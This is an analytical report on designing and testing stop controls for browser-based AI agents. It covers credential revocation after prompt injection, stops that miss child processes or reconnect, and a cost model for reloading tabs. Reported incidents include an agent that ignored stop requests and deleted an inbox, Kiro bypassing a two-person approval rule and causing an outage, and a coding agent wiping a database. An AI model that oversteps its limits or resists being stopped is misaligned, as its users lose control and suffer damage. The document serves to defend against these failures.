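A stop should end the session at the website when someone may have copied the cookie, either in a detected attack or during a run in which a compromised agent could read cookies. Until the website ends the session, the attacker's copy still works. The user may lose a half-finished expense claim, but that matters less than shutting out the attacker. The user could copy the text out first, but only if this is quick, since the attacker can use the account in the meantime. Deleting the cookie from Chrome would interrupt the user and leave the attacker signed in.

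### Separate credentials for the agent

Defenders of the view can reply that agents shouldn't share the user's sign-ins. If the agent had its own credential, a stop could revoke it and leave the user signed in.

OpenAI's products already separate the agent's sign-ins from the user's to some extent. The cloud browser has its own cookies, and so does the browser inside the desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Clearing either set of cookies should leave the user's Chrome signed in. But once the user has signed in to the mail service in either browser, the agent can generally do whatever the user can there, including approve a consent page.

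Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since retired, had a stricter option called logged-out mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, an agent in this mode did not use existing cookies and was signed in to an account only with the user's specific approval. This limited how many accounts a hijacked agent could reach, but not what it could do in an account the user had approved.

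*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* goes further by recommending a permanent identity record for each agent, combined with short-lived, narrow permissions. The record can be registered, active, suspended or retired. "Suspended" would suit a stopped agent well, since the agent loses its access but the record of what it did remains.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by South and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes ending an agent's active session from removing its identity and all its permissions. Removal would be excessive for most stops, but it can be justified after an attack, because an agent whose session has merely ended may keep its registration and trusted connections, which the attacker could use later.

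Short-lived permissions also reduce the delay. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* discusses tokens that last five minutes. With these, a stop at a random moment leaves the agent with two and a half minutes of access on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. This holds even if the service is never notified of the stop, as long as the issuer refuses to renew the token. However, a 40-minute task requires eight of these tokens, and each renewal can delay the agent.

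Tokens can be revoked early for applications as well as human users. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses using Microsoft's notifications to revoke the tokens of service principals, the identities that Entra gives to applications. This is much faster than waiting 60 or 90 minutes for a token to expire.

This helps browser agents less than other software because they work on pages built for people. Those pages rely on the cookie from an ordinary sign-in, and few sites are likely to offer a weaker one for agents. Hossen notes that a service would have to recognize a session as agent-driven and learn the task's limits through a channel that web pages can't write to. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agent and the service, so it could build this now, but a shopper whose agent runs in a browser extension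 would need the shop to build it.

Using separate browsers also removes some of what makes these agents useful. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and ChatGPT can work on the same live page in the same signed-in session. The user in the running example shared tab A with the agent this way. With separate browsers, the two could share the claim only if the expense system saved it on its server.

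Giving the agent a separate credential wouldn't by itself make the mailbox grant revocable with it. The mail service records the grant in the user's name, as an agreement between the user and the outside application. RFC 7009 lets a revocation spread to other tokens from the same grant, but it has no rule that connects a grant to the credential that approved it. Unless the service records which credential approved the grant and uses that record, revoking the agent's credential leaves the outside application's access in place.

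A narrow credential would do more good before the stop. If it let the agent read and draft mail but not approve access for others, the agent's click on the consent page would have failed, and there would have been no access grant for the stop to withdraw. This seems the best argument for separate credentials, and it is more about prevention than about stopping.

### One grant to withdraw and three sign-ins to keep

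In the running example, the mailbox is the first priority because an outside application can read the mail. A stop that signed the user out of every site would disrupt all three tabs but wouldn't end the application's access, because its tokens don't depend on the user's sign-in session. The user has to remove the application in the mail service's settings.

The browser can make removing the grant much easier. It displayed the consent page a minute earlier, so it could save the page's address and the application's name and show them at the top of the stop panel, with a link to the service's permissions page. Withdrawing the grant automatically would be harder to justify, since the user may have asked the agent to connect that application. A user who is unsure should remove the grant, because a mistaken removal normally means one more visit to a consent page, while waiting gives the application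 more time to copy mail.

The panel should also warn that the application may keep its access for a while after the removal, perhaps an hour or more if its token is self-contained. The user cannot take back anything it has already copied. If the grant let the application change the mailbox as well as read it, the user should check for new forwarding rules, because a rule would keep forwarding mail after the last token expired.

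The sign-ins for the expense system, the mail service and the shop can stay active unless there are signs of an attack. If there are, the user should copy the text out of tabs A and B and then end the sessions at the websites, preferably from another device. This may lose the shop's reply in tab C, but the user can sign in again and look up the order.

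## Whether a stop reaches everything that is running and stays in force

Someone who presses stop and begins to correct the expense claim in tab A is relying on the agent to have stopped, but agents don't always stop. One user reported that an agent carried on through several typed requests to stop, and a developer found a command still running after the screen had shown it as interrupted. In another project, new code would have reconnected an agent moments after its user had removed it.

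### Failed stops in the incident record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed the people using or encountering it. The researchers used product names, tags and titles to pick 950 candidates from the 3,754 entries in two public databases, then checked each against the news reports behind it. They dropped 255 that involved no deployed agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and a person. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions. The team then revised the groups in more than sixteen rounds and arrived at 12 kinds of failure, though one incident can belong to several.

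In 42 incidents, an attempt to stop or override an agent, or to hand its work to a human, didn't restore human control. In 17 of these, the agent was working on its own between the times its user was involved, as a browser agent does. For example, a bot at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Many of the other 25 involved a chatbot that carried on after its user objected, which is a different problem.

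In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect, and in 54 of those the agent was working on its own. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, which was probably too fast for anyone to stop it even with a flawless stop button.

These counts show what people reported, and Wang and colleagues don't treat them as a measure of how common each failure is. They also checked a random sample of 280 entries their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total. All 23 fit the existing 12 kinds of failure, so the list of kinds is probably more complete than the list of incidents.

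Their main finding is that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between the points where the user is involved. Whoever deploys the agent decides this, so a better model doesn't necessarily help. They also found that people who regained control generally did so by some means other than the channel they used to give instructions. For example, when a man's Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at 2 a.m. in his empty apartment in Germany, he couldn't silence it from his phone. It stopped when police went in and unplugged it.

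### Asking the model to stop

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she agreed.

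The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw makes room by compressing older parts of the conversation, a step called compaction. According to Yue, as reported in LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval during compaction.

Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshot of the chat, in which she asks what is going on while the agent runs one command after another. One, labeled "Nuclear option", would trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on the agent's keep list. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026), she typed "do not do that" and some variations on "stop", but never the word by itself. The agent continued until she ran to her Mac mini, which hosted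 the agent, and ended its processes.

The missing one-word message matters because, as someone replied to her on X, a plain "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its current run. The program checks each incoming message against a list of stop phrases and ends the run itself if the whole message matches one. It passes other messages to the model as text. So typing "stop" could have a completely different effect from typing "stop, don't do anything" in the same box.

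A request that goes to the model can fail at several points:

- The model doesn't see the message until the program next calls it. A long script or list of commands may finish first.
- The message is a small part of everything the model reads, which may include hundreds of emails or a hostile page with instructions of its own. Compaction can also remove or blur it.
- The model has to work out what the user means. "Do not do that" could refer to the last command or to the whole task.
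- Even if the model agrees to stop, actions it chose earlier may still be in the queue.

A control outside the model avoids all of these because ordinary code refuses the next command, whatever the model outputs. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction about rules that users set in advance, describing a prohibition typed into a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others". Yue's instruction to wait for approval and her later requests to stop both had this weakness.

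OpenClaw (2026) extended its list of stop phrases in version 2026.2.24, released on February 25 according to its update feed. It added "stop openclaw", "please stop", stop words in nine more languages and, as an exact match, "do not do that". The release notes don't mention Yue, but "do not do that" was one of her messages, and the timing suggests a connection.

The whole message still has to match an entry on the list of stop commands, so "stop deleting my email" presumably still goes to the model. This strictness keeps the program from aborting on an instruction like "Stop at the first hotel under $150". But however long the list gets, a user in a panic has to guess which words are on it. It would be safer to suspend the run whenever a message arrives, before the model decides whether the user meant a stop, a correction or a passing remark. This would add a few seconds per message.

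A stop button requires no interpretation, provided it is on the device the user is holding. Typed messages are still better for correcting an agent, since the user can't use a stop button to explain which hotel they wanted.

The only evidence for this case is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that none of it is real. Accounts of the damage also differ. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but LatestLY quotes the agent's message afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archived mail isn't deleted, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of the emails.

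### "Interrupted" on the screen, running on the computer

A stop that doesn't depend on the model can still miss things the agent has started. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes such a failure in a framework for building agents. In a test, an operator approved a terminal command that waits for two minutes, then pressed Stop. The chat interface promptly showed the command as interrupted, with an error code, but a check of the computer's processes still found the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the waiting command it had started.

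ConnectOnion's framework runs such a tool in a thread, a separate line of execution within the agent program. Python has no safe way to kill an arbitrary thread, so when the user presses Stop, the framework abandons the thread and ignores anything it produces later. This keeps late results out of the conversation but does not stop the outside program that the thread was waiting for. The terminal tool also could not detect that the user had pressed Stop.

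To fix this, the developers made the tool check repeatedly for a stop while the command runs. The tool now also starts each shell in its own process group, which the operating system can signal as a unit. On a stop, the tool sends every process in the group a termination signal, waits briefly, and kills the group if any process is still running. Killing only the shell wouldn't have been enough, because programs it started can outlive it. The fix covers hosted runs, and direct local calls behave as before. A program that moves itself into a new group, as many background services do, would also keep running after a stop.

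The developers' new test for this is a good model for other products. It starts a real child process, records its process ID, and sends the same interrupt as the Stop button. It passes only if the process with that ID no longer exists. A test that checked only the chat interface would have passed despite the fault.

In a browser agent, the process that survives a stop could be a script that makes dozens of clicks, the kind OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra. If the script has its own connection to the browser and the stop only abandons the thread waiting for it, the script keeps clicking while the panel shows that the run has ended. A gate inside the browser could block those clicks. Without one, the stop has to kill the script's process.

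### Work that continues elsewhere

Yue's agent reached Gmail through a terminal program, so pressing Cancel on Chrome's warning bar wouldn't have affected it. An agent that has both a browser and a terminal can continue with one after losing the other. A stop that detaches the browser without ending the run may make this more likely, because the model still has its task, gets errors when it tries to click, and may try another route to the same mailbox.

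The other tool can also run on another machine. For example, Gemini Spark may continue in its remote browser after a stop in Chrome's side panel. Google's help page for auto browse doesn't mention Spark, so it doesn't settle whether this happens. Someone who clicked Stop or closed the task's tab would reasonably think the work was over.

Gemini can also run several tasks in Chrome at once, and Google describes the Stop button as stopping "a task". A switch in Chrome's settings, "Let Gemini browse for you", turns off the agent's browsing altogether, but Google doesn't say whether this ends tasks already under way. The person who told Yue about OpenClaw's one-word stop added that she would need to repeat it if several tasks were queued. A user who sends it once and sees the next task begin will think it didn't work.

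According to OpenClaw's *Get started*, a Mac user can copy cookies, and with them their sign-ins, from Chrome into a separate browser that OpenClaw manages. If that browser is on another machine, an optional sync can send it cookies for the sites the user has allowed, either once or continuously. To cut the agent off completely, a stop would have to end the sync and halt the other browser too. Otherwise, the agent could keep working as the signed-in user on a machine that nobody is watching.

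In ConnectOnion, the framework discards late results, and each tool has to provide a way to end the processes, network connections, browser jobs and provider sessions it has started. For a single button to stop all of these, the agent program needs a list of everything the run has started. It should add each item to the list at the start, because searching for items after the user presses stop takes time and may miss some. The list still won't include a program that one of the agent's scripts has started without reporting it. Running all of the agent's local tools in a container would catch those programs, because the operating system can shut down the whole container.

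### Reconnecting after the user presses Cancel

Some automatic reconnection is useful. Chrome's debugger can detach from a tab when the page changes, which is common on sites such as Gmail and Google Calendar. OpenClaw's browser extension used to lose the connection permanently when this happened, until a change dated February 24, 2026 made it re-attach automatically. The extension checks whether the tab has closed or only the page has changed. If the tab is still open, it tries to re-attach up to three times, with delays of 300, 700 and 1,500 milliseconds.

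Pressing Cancel on Chrome's warning bar also detaches the extension and leaves the tab open. With this change alone, the extension could have re-attached a fraction of a second after the user removed it, a problem the developer described as a "re-attach loop that fights user intent". OpenClaw then made the extension check the reason given in the detach event and stay detached if the user had pressed Cancel or opened the developer tools.

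The developer made this second change in response to an automated code review. Both changes are timestamped to the same second, so the fault was probably fixed before the code reached anyone, and neither record shows a user pressing Cancel and having the agent reconnect. The mistake is still easy to repeat, because the code that keeps an agent connected and the code that lets a user disconnect it respond to the same event.

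The fix also leaves a gap because it forbids re-attachment only for listed reasons and allows it in other cases where the tab is still open. If a future version of Chrome reported a user's Cancel under a different name, the extension would attach again. A safer rule would allow re-attachment only while the run is active and the stop counter has not changed since the extension first attached.

OpenClaw's extension also connects to a relay server that passes on the agent's commands. In one version of the code, when this connection drops, the extension rejects outstanding requests but stays attached to the tabs and schedules an attempt to reconnect. According to a comment in the code, this lets the attachments survive brief interruptions. But if the user stops the agent by ending the server's processes, the extension also stays attached and waits. Once the server is running again, perhaps after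 a reboot, commands could reach the tabs without the user doing anything in Chrome.

The extension that OpenClaw now recommends lets the user choose which tabs to share. This limits what a reconnected agent can reach but doesn't by itself stop the agent from reconnecting.

### Five requirements and how to test them

These cases suggest five requirements for a stop control. A developer can test each of them without waiting for an accident.

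| Requirement | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| The stop works without the model's cooperation | Replace the model with a program that ignores all messages and always answers with another click, then press stop | No further click reaches the page |
| The stop reaches child processes and other tools | In one run, start a script, a terminal command with a child process, and a remote browser, then press stop once | None of them is still running |
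| The interface confirms only what the product has observed | Cut the network connection to the remote browser, then press stop | The panel warns that the remote browser may still be running |
| Nothing reconnects automatically | After the stop, change the page in each tab, restart the agent program and Chrome, and wait ten minutes | The agent has no connection to any tab |
| Only a deliberate act by the user restarts the agent | After the stop, click in the page, let a scheduled task come due, and have the agent try to press "Resume" | The agent stays stopped |

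The first test needs the uncooperative stand-in for the model. A capable real model will often obey a typed request to stop, so a product that depends entirely on the model's cooperation could pass many times.

The reconnection test has to wait before checking the tab. OpenClaw's extension would have waited 300 milliseconds after Cancel before first trying to reconnect, so an immediate check would have found nothing wrong. The restarts test whether the stop is stored only in memory. Chrome shuts down an extension's background code when it is idle, which erases a stop flag held only in that code's memory, so the extension should save the flag to disk.

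A stop is easiest to confirm on the user's own machine, where the operating system can list the processes still running and Chrome can report which tabs have a debugger attached. Only the provider can confirm that a remote browser has stopped, and that confirmation won't arrive if the network fails. The panel should then show something like "Stopped on this computer, remote browser not confirmed". It also shouldn't show mailbox access as ended just because the grant has ended, since a token can outlast the grant.

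A provider could make remote runs depend on regular permission to continue. The user's machine might renew the permission every 30 seconds, and the run would end if a renewal didn't arrive. A stop would then take effect within about half a minute, even if the stop command never got through. But closing the laptop would also end the run, and many people use remote agents so that work can continue with the laptop closed. The inconvenience seems worthwhile for runs that can spend money or change account permissions, but excessive for a run that only compares hotel prices.

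A stop should also hold against the agent itself, because an agent with the user's powers may be able to undo it. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025. This let it bypass a rule that two people had to approve changes to live systems, and it took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An agent that can click anywhere on the screen could likewise press "Resume". If the agent can act only within web pages, putting that button in the browser's own toolbar is enough to prevent this. If it controls the whole desktop, the stop needs a stronger barrier, such as a "Resume" button that ignores clicks generated by software.

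A new instruction in the chat can reasonably start a new run, because the user has to write and send it. But it shouldn't resume the old run's queue or reattach the agent to tabs A, B and C without asking. Safety rules for machinery are similar in that resetting an emergency stop permits a restart but doesn't start the machine.

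## Weighing lost work against harm left in the page

Once the agent has stopped and can't restart itself, the user or the browser still has to decide what to do with each open tab. A rough calculation can weigh the work a reload would destroy against the harm that might remain in the page and show which facts matter most.

### A rule for a single tab

Four quantities decide the matter for one tab:

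- *p* is the chance that the page still holds something harmful that the user won't notice in time.
- *H* is the harm it would do if the page stays as it is.
- *W* is the value of the unsaved work that a reload would destroy.
- *r* is the expected harm from the reload itself, such as a second payment.

Leaving the page as it is causes an average loss of *pH*, and reloading it causes a loss of *W* + *r*. Reloading is better when *pH* > *W* + *r*, or equivalently when *p* is above the break-even chance of (*W* + *r*)/*H*.

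*H* should include only harm that a reload would remove. It should exclude the mailbox grant and a wrong figure that the site has already saved, because both remain after a reload.

Here are two cases in minutes of the user's time. All the numbers are invented.

| | Long form, routine correction | Blank search page, suspected injection |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 2% | 20% |
| *H* | 60 | 600 |
| *pH* | 1.2 | 120 |
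| *W* | 20 | 0.5 |
| *r* | 1 | 0.5 |
| *W* + *r* | 21 | 1 |
| Break-even *p* | 35% | 0.17% |
| Better choice | Leave | Reload |

In the form, the user pressed stop because the agent had chosen the wrong cost code. They know about that mistake and will fix it, so *p* covers only a further mistake that they would miss. They might lose an hour to such a mistake when the finance department rejects the claim. On the search page, the user can lose only a query.

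Nobody can estimate *p* well, but neither answer depends on a precise estimate. In the form, *p* would have to be more than 17 times higher to justify a reload, and on the search page it would have to be 120 times lower to justify leaving the page as it is.

The hard case is a long form after a suspected injection. With *p* and *H* from the search page and *W* and *r* from the form, the comparison is 120 against 21, so the user should reload, even though that loses 20 minutes of work. Copying the text out first would reduce *W* to the few minutes it takes to paste it back.

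### What the four quantities depend on

The balance depends partly on who typed the content. The agent can retype its own text, but the user's words are hard to replace. The agent's mistakes are also in the text it typed. A tab full of the agent's text therefore has a lower *W* and a higher *p* than a tab full of the user's text.

If the site saves drafts, a reload loses less of the user's work. But the site may have saved the agent's text along with the user's, in which case a reload will bring both back.

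*Whether a request is unresolved.* This mostly affects *r*. Suppose that reloading tab C leads to a second payment one time in 20, and that getting the money back takes two hours. Then *r* is 6 minutes, before counting the loss of the shop's reply. (These numbers are invented too.)

Both *p* and *H* depend partly on why the user pressed stop. They should go up if the user saw an unfamiliar bank page, but not if the user only lost patience with a slow agent, which is no sign of danger.

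A browser can partly infer the first three from the page and its network traffic. It can't detect the user's reason for stopping, so it needs an estimate of what an unexplained stop usually means.

### How often people interrupt agents

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code. A turn there runs from the user's instruction until Claude stops working. Anthropic reports that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users also let Claude work without approval for each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in, though it adds that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

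When people interrupt this often for ordinary reasons, an unexplained stop is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that one agent run in 10,000 meets an attack, and that users stop half of the attacked runs and 5% of all others. In a million runs, they would stop 50 attacked runs and about 50,000 ordinary ones. A stop therefore raises the chance of an attack tenfold, but only to 0.1%. With *H* at 600 minutes, *pH* is then 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds, and an automatic reload is worthwhile only in a tab where *W* + *r* is less than that.

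A warning from a monitor, or a user clicking "something is wrong here", could raise *p* a hundredfold. That alone would justify having two stop buttons, an ordinary one and one for when something seems wrong.

Guessing the reason from the user's behavior looks unpromising, because it must be harder than predicting when a user will intervene, which is already difficult. Huq and colleagues trained models to predict the steps at which a person would intervene. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.30 on the steps with an intervention, where 1 would mean catching every intervention with no false alarms. Its accuracy across all steps was 85%, the same as a rule that always predicted "no intervention".

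### Emergencies in the data

None of these figures measures emergencies. Counts of interruptions leave out every run that went badly wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic's counts cover one coding product between late 2025 and early 2026, and no person read the underlying conversations. The company also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. But nearly half of all actions taken through the API are for software engineering, and an agent that shops and sends mail will presumably take irreversible steps more often.

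Small studies can't establish how often attacks occur. Huq and colleagues recorded 400 runs, and even if none of them had met an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. (When something never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence.) If we use 0.75% instead of one in 10,000 in the calculation above, attacks cause about 7% of stops. *pH* is then 42 minutes, so the rule favors reloading even a form with 20 minutes of typing in it.

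So the right default for an unexplained stop depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured, and 400 quiet runs wouldn't settle it.

### What users have seen when they press stop

A user who has watched the agent may be able to supply a better *p* than the browser can, but users often haven't been watching. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people tasks with agents that build small web tools or generate video. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time away from it, answering email or browsing lunch menus. All of them worked at a large technology company and had nothing of their own at stake, so people might watch more closely while an agent uses their bank card. Still, a user who comes back and presses stop may have missed the last minute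 of clicks.

Watching doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator on websites designed to manipulate visitors, with traps such as boxes already ticked in the site's favor. The viewers often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided the trap without identifying it. Two viewers looked only at the tab the agent had opened. Compared with people doing the tasks themselves, viewers avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often, four equally often and two less often.

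A user can be right to press stop without being able to explain why. A product that asks for the reason should offer "not sure" as an answer, and treat that answer as signaling more danger than a routine correction does.

Asking users how confident they are would help less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they caught varied substantially.

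### Four policies for the three tabs

Suppose that the agent opened tab C to make the purchase and that the user already had tabs A and B open.

| Policy | Tab A: expense claim | Tab B: email draft | Tab C: payment | Mailbox grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | Keeps both halves, including the agent's mistakes | Keeps the draft | The reply can still arrive; the user might press "Pay" again | Still active |
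| Reload everything | Probably loses both halves | Brings back the last saved version, if there is one | Loses the reply; risks a second payment | Still active |
| Reload only agent-owned tabs | Same as leaving it | Same as leaving it | Same as reloading it | Still active |
| Freeze, then ask | Keeps both halves; the page's scripts can't run | Keeps the draft; automatic saving stops | The reply can't appear until the tab runs again | Still active |

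Reloading only the agent's tabs works badly here because it spares the two tabs where a reload would lose some typing and reloads the one where it could cost money. The browser can estimate *W* fairly well from who owns a tab, but it can't estimate *r* that way.

Freezing gives the best result for tab A and a good one for tab B, but tab C must be exempt so that it can show the shop's reply. With that exemption, the only disadvantages of freezing in this example are that the user has to answer a question and the draft isn't saved during the freeze.

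The last column is the same for every policy because the grant lies outside the tabs. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, calls effects outside the tabs the "blind spot" of stopping. A stop panel that covers only tabs would hide the most urgent item.

### Halting first and asking afterwards

A two-step stop combines two of these policies. One press halts the agent immediately and changes no page. A panel then offers a choice for each tab, such as keeping it, opening a clean copy beside it, or reloading it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some support for separating the two steps. It recommends graded interventions, from slowing an agent down to ending it, and distinguishes undoing an agent's effects from halting the agent.

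Let *D* be the part of *H* that happens before the user answers. By the rule, waiting for an answer is better than reloading at once if *pD* is less than *W* + *r*, ignoring the few seconds the question takes and the chance of a bad answer. For a wrong cost code, *D* is zero because the error does no harm until someone submits the claim.

People also seem to want different things after something has gone wrong. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, showed people written accounts of harm that an agent had caused, each with two plans for repairing it. Across 1,130 comparisons, people tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, which counts against reloading every tab by default. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and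 1 is full agreement).

Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in priorities, which would be a good reason to ask each user. But hurried or careless ratings would also produce low agreement, and none of the raters stood to lose their own work. I think the study mildly supports asking each user.

The serious weakness is that a page's scripts keep running while the user reads the panel. On a hostile page, *D* can be almost as large as *H*, because a script needs only a fraction of a second to submit a form or copy an open email. Slower harm may also occur before the user answers. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to contain faults among several cooperating agents. In its smart-home test, an assistant read a corrupted schedule and kept sending bad commands to a lamp. An alert came 15 seconds into the assistant's work, and the first command that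 was still preventable came a median of 7.6 seconds after that. A user who has just pressed stop in alarm could easily spend that long reading three options.

Emptying the queue wouldn't have helped much in seven other workflows. The agents had issued only one of 76 preventable effects by the time of the alert, and the rest would come from work that hadn't run yet. Emptying the queue would also do little to stop a script with a timer, because its next click isn't in any queue when the user presses stop.

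The remedy is to freeze suspicious tabs during the halt, before asking the user anything. Freezing changes none of the text, so the main promise of the first step still holds. However, a service worker or another open tab from the same site can keep running. If a page stays frozen too long, it may also lose its connection to the server, or its sign-in session may expire. If tab C itself is suspicious, the browser should still freeze it and let the user check the shop's order list in a new tab.

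The user's answer depends on the evidence in the panel. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant whose agent was ordering food. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. As with grants, the agent's account is unreliable, so the panel should describe what is in the page now. Even a better display may not be enough. The researchers' redesigned display helped 12 people find errors faster, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

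Some users will press stop and walk away without answering. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent*, a position paper on agents that work in the background, that a question that can wait should stay attached to its task until the user returns, and that the interface should show when the agent can't establish the current state. For a stop control, this means a suspicious tab stays frozen with the question still open. If a timer reloaded the tab after five minutes, a user who had stepped away for longer would lose their work.

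### An experiment with stops at random points

Researchers can measure most of the quantities in the rule and already have much of what they need to do so. The replayed web tasks of Zou and colleagues are close to a suitable test, but their interruptions never end the run, so researchers can't use them to measure what a stop leaves behind.

An experiment on stops could reuse the same kind of websites, which researchers host themselves and can reset at will. It would run as follows:

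1. Record agents on tasks that include a form half filled by a simulated user, an email draft, a payment with a delayed reply, and a consent page.
2. In a known share of the runs, plant something harmful, such as a wrong account number or a script that submits a form after five seconds. Leave the other runs clean.
3. Replay each run and press stop at a random moment, including moments in the middle of an action. Add extra stops just after payments and consents, since purely random ones would rarely land there.
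4. Save the complete state at the stop, including the websites' own databases, and apply each of the four policies to an identical copy.
5. Let a simulated user finish the task by hand, then score the result.

Using identical copies matters because a policy could otherwise look good just by drawing easier stops.

The three scores would be lost work, remaining harm and duplicated actions. *Lost work* is the time it takes to recreate whatever the user typed and can't get back. *Remaining harm* is the damage the planted script or wrong entry goes on to do, plus any grant still active at the end. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar measure, unrecovered effects and their cost, for cases where restoring a system does not account for consequences outside it. *Duplicated actions* are second payments, messages or submissions.

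Duplicates are a real problem in agent software. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) collected 13 public reports of failures in the stop and pause functions of agent frameworks, and at least six concerned steps that ran again when someone resumed a task. (The paper presents the reports as proof that such failures occur outside the laboratory, and doesn't estimate how common they are.)

The scores should come from the websites' own records, after a wait long enough for any command still running to finish. In a test reported in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command still ran to the end in all three attempts. An experimenter who scored a run after five seconds would have wrongly recorded a clean stop.

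Zhan and colleagues report the harm that got through beside the healthy work that survived, which is a good model for presenting the results. After the late alert, blocking the faulty schedule at its source let through 13 bad lamp commands per run, the same as doing nothing. Blocking every device stopped all 13, but it also stopped all ten commands from an unrelated automation. A policy that traced which agents had read the bad data stopped all 13 bad commands and let the ten unrelated ones through.

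Their results also depend on how they defined harm. One version of the tracing policy still gave users about 33 answers per run based on the bad schedule, but it counted as a success because the researchers had chosen to protect the devices and not the answers. Researchers running a browser experiment would face the same choice, for example over a draft that the mail service saves with half a sentence from the agent in it. They should report the three scores separately, then show how the best policy changes with the weight given to each kind of harm.

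Freezing and asking needs a person to answer, so simulations can only set limits on the result. One simulated user would always choose correctly, and another would always click the first button. The real result lies somewhere between the two, and measuring it would require a second stage with real participants, preferably using work they had typed themselves and would mind losing.

The number of stops matters most for rare outcomes. By the rule of three, 300 independent stops without a duplicate payment would put the rate below about 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000. Automated replays could produce that many, but they should cover many different tasks, because 3,000 stops in one checkout would show only that this checkout is safe.

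The experiment would estimate *W*, *r* and the share of *H* that each policy removes. It can't estimate *p*, because the researchers decide how many runs to contaminate. Vendors would have to estimate *p* by counting how many stops in ordinary use follow a monitor's warning, and how many users report a fraudulent payment or an unknown forwarding rule in the following weeks. These counts would still miss attacks that nobody discovers.

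## How browser stop controls compare with other ways of shutting agents down

Long before browser agents existed, factories and stock exchanges had to decide what a stop should cut off and restore. Companies and governments are now deciding the same for AI agents of all kinds. Their designs differ in who triggers the stop, what it cuts off and restores, what the designers assume about the agent, and how work restarts.

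| Design | Who or what triggers it | What it cuts | What it restores | What it assumes about the agent | How work restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's Stop button | The user | The agent's actions and its access to the tabs | Nothing | Nothing; it works whatever the model outputs | The user starts a new task |
| Machine emergency stop | Anyone within reach of the button | Power to the moving parts, sometimes after braking | Nothing | That the machine can't override the button | Someone resets the button, then starts the machine separately |
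| Exchange kill switch | The trading firm, the exchange or, in a related design, a lost connection | New orders | It withdraws open orders; completed trades stand | That every order identifies its sender | The firm regains permission to trade |
| Company-wide agent control | An authorized administrator | The agent's execution, network access or permissions | Nothing the agent changed | That the company can find and identify the agent | An administrator restores access |
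| Stop signal in a web page | The website's owner | Nothing directly; the text asks the agent to stop | Nothing | That the agent reads the text and obeys | Nothing prevents a restart |
| Government order under a proposed US law | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The model's answers or users' access to them | Possibly the service, on a backup system | That its developer can still shut it down | The bill sets out no procedure |

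### Braking a machine before cutting its power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- *Category 0* removes power from the machine's motors and other moving parts at once.
- *Category 1* keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then removes it.
- *Category 2* also brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards.

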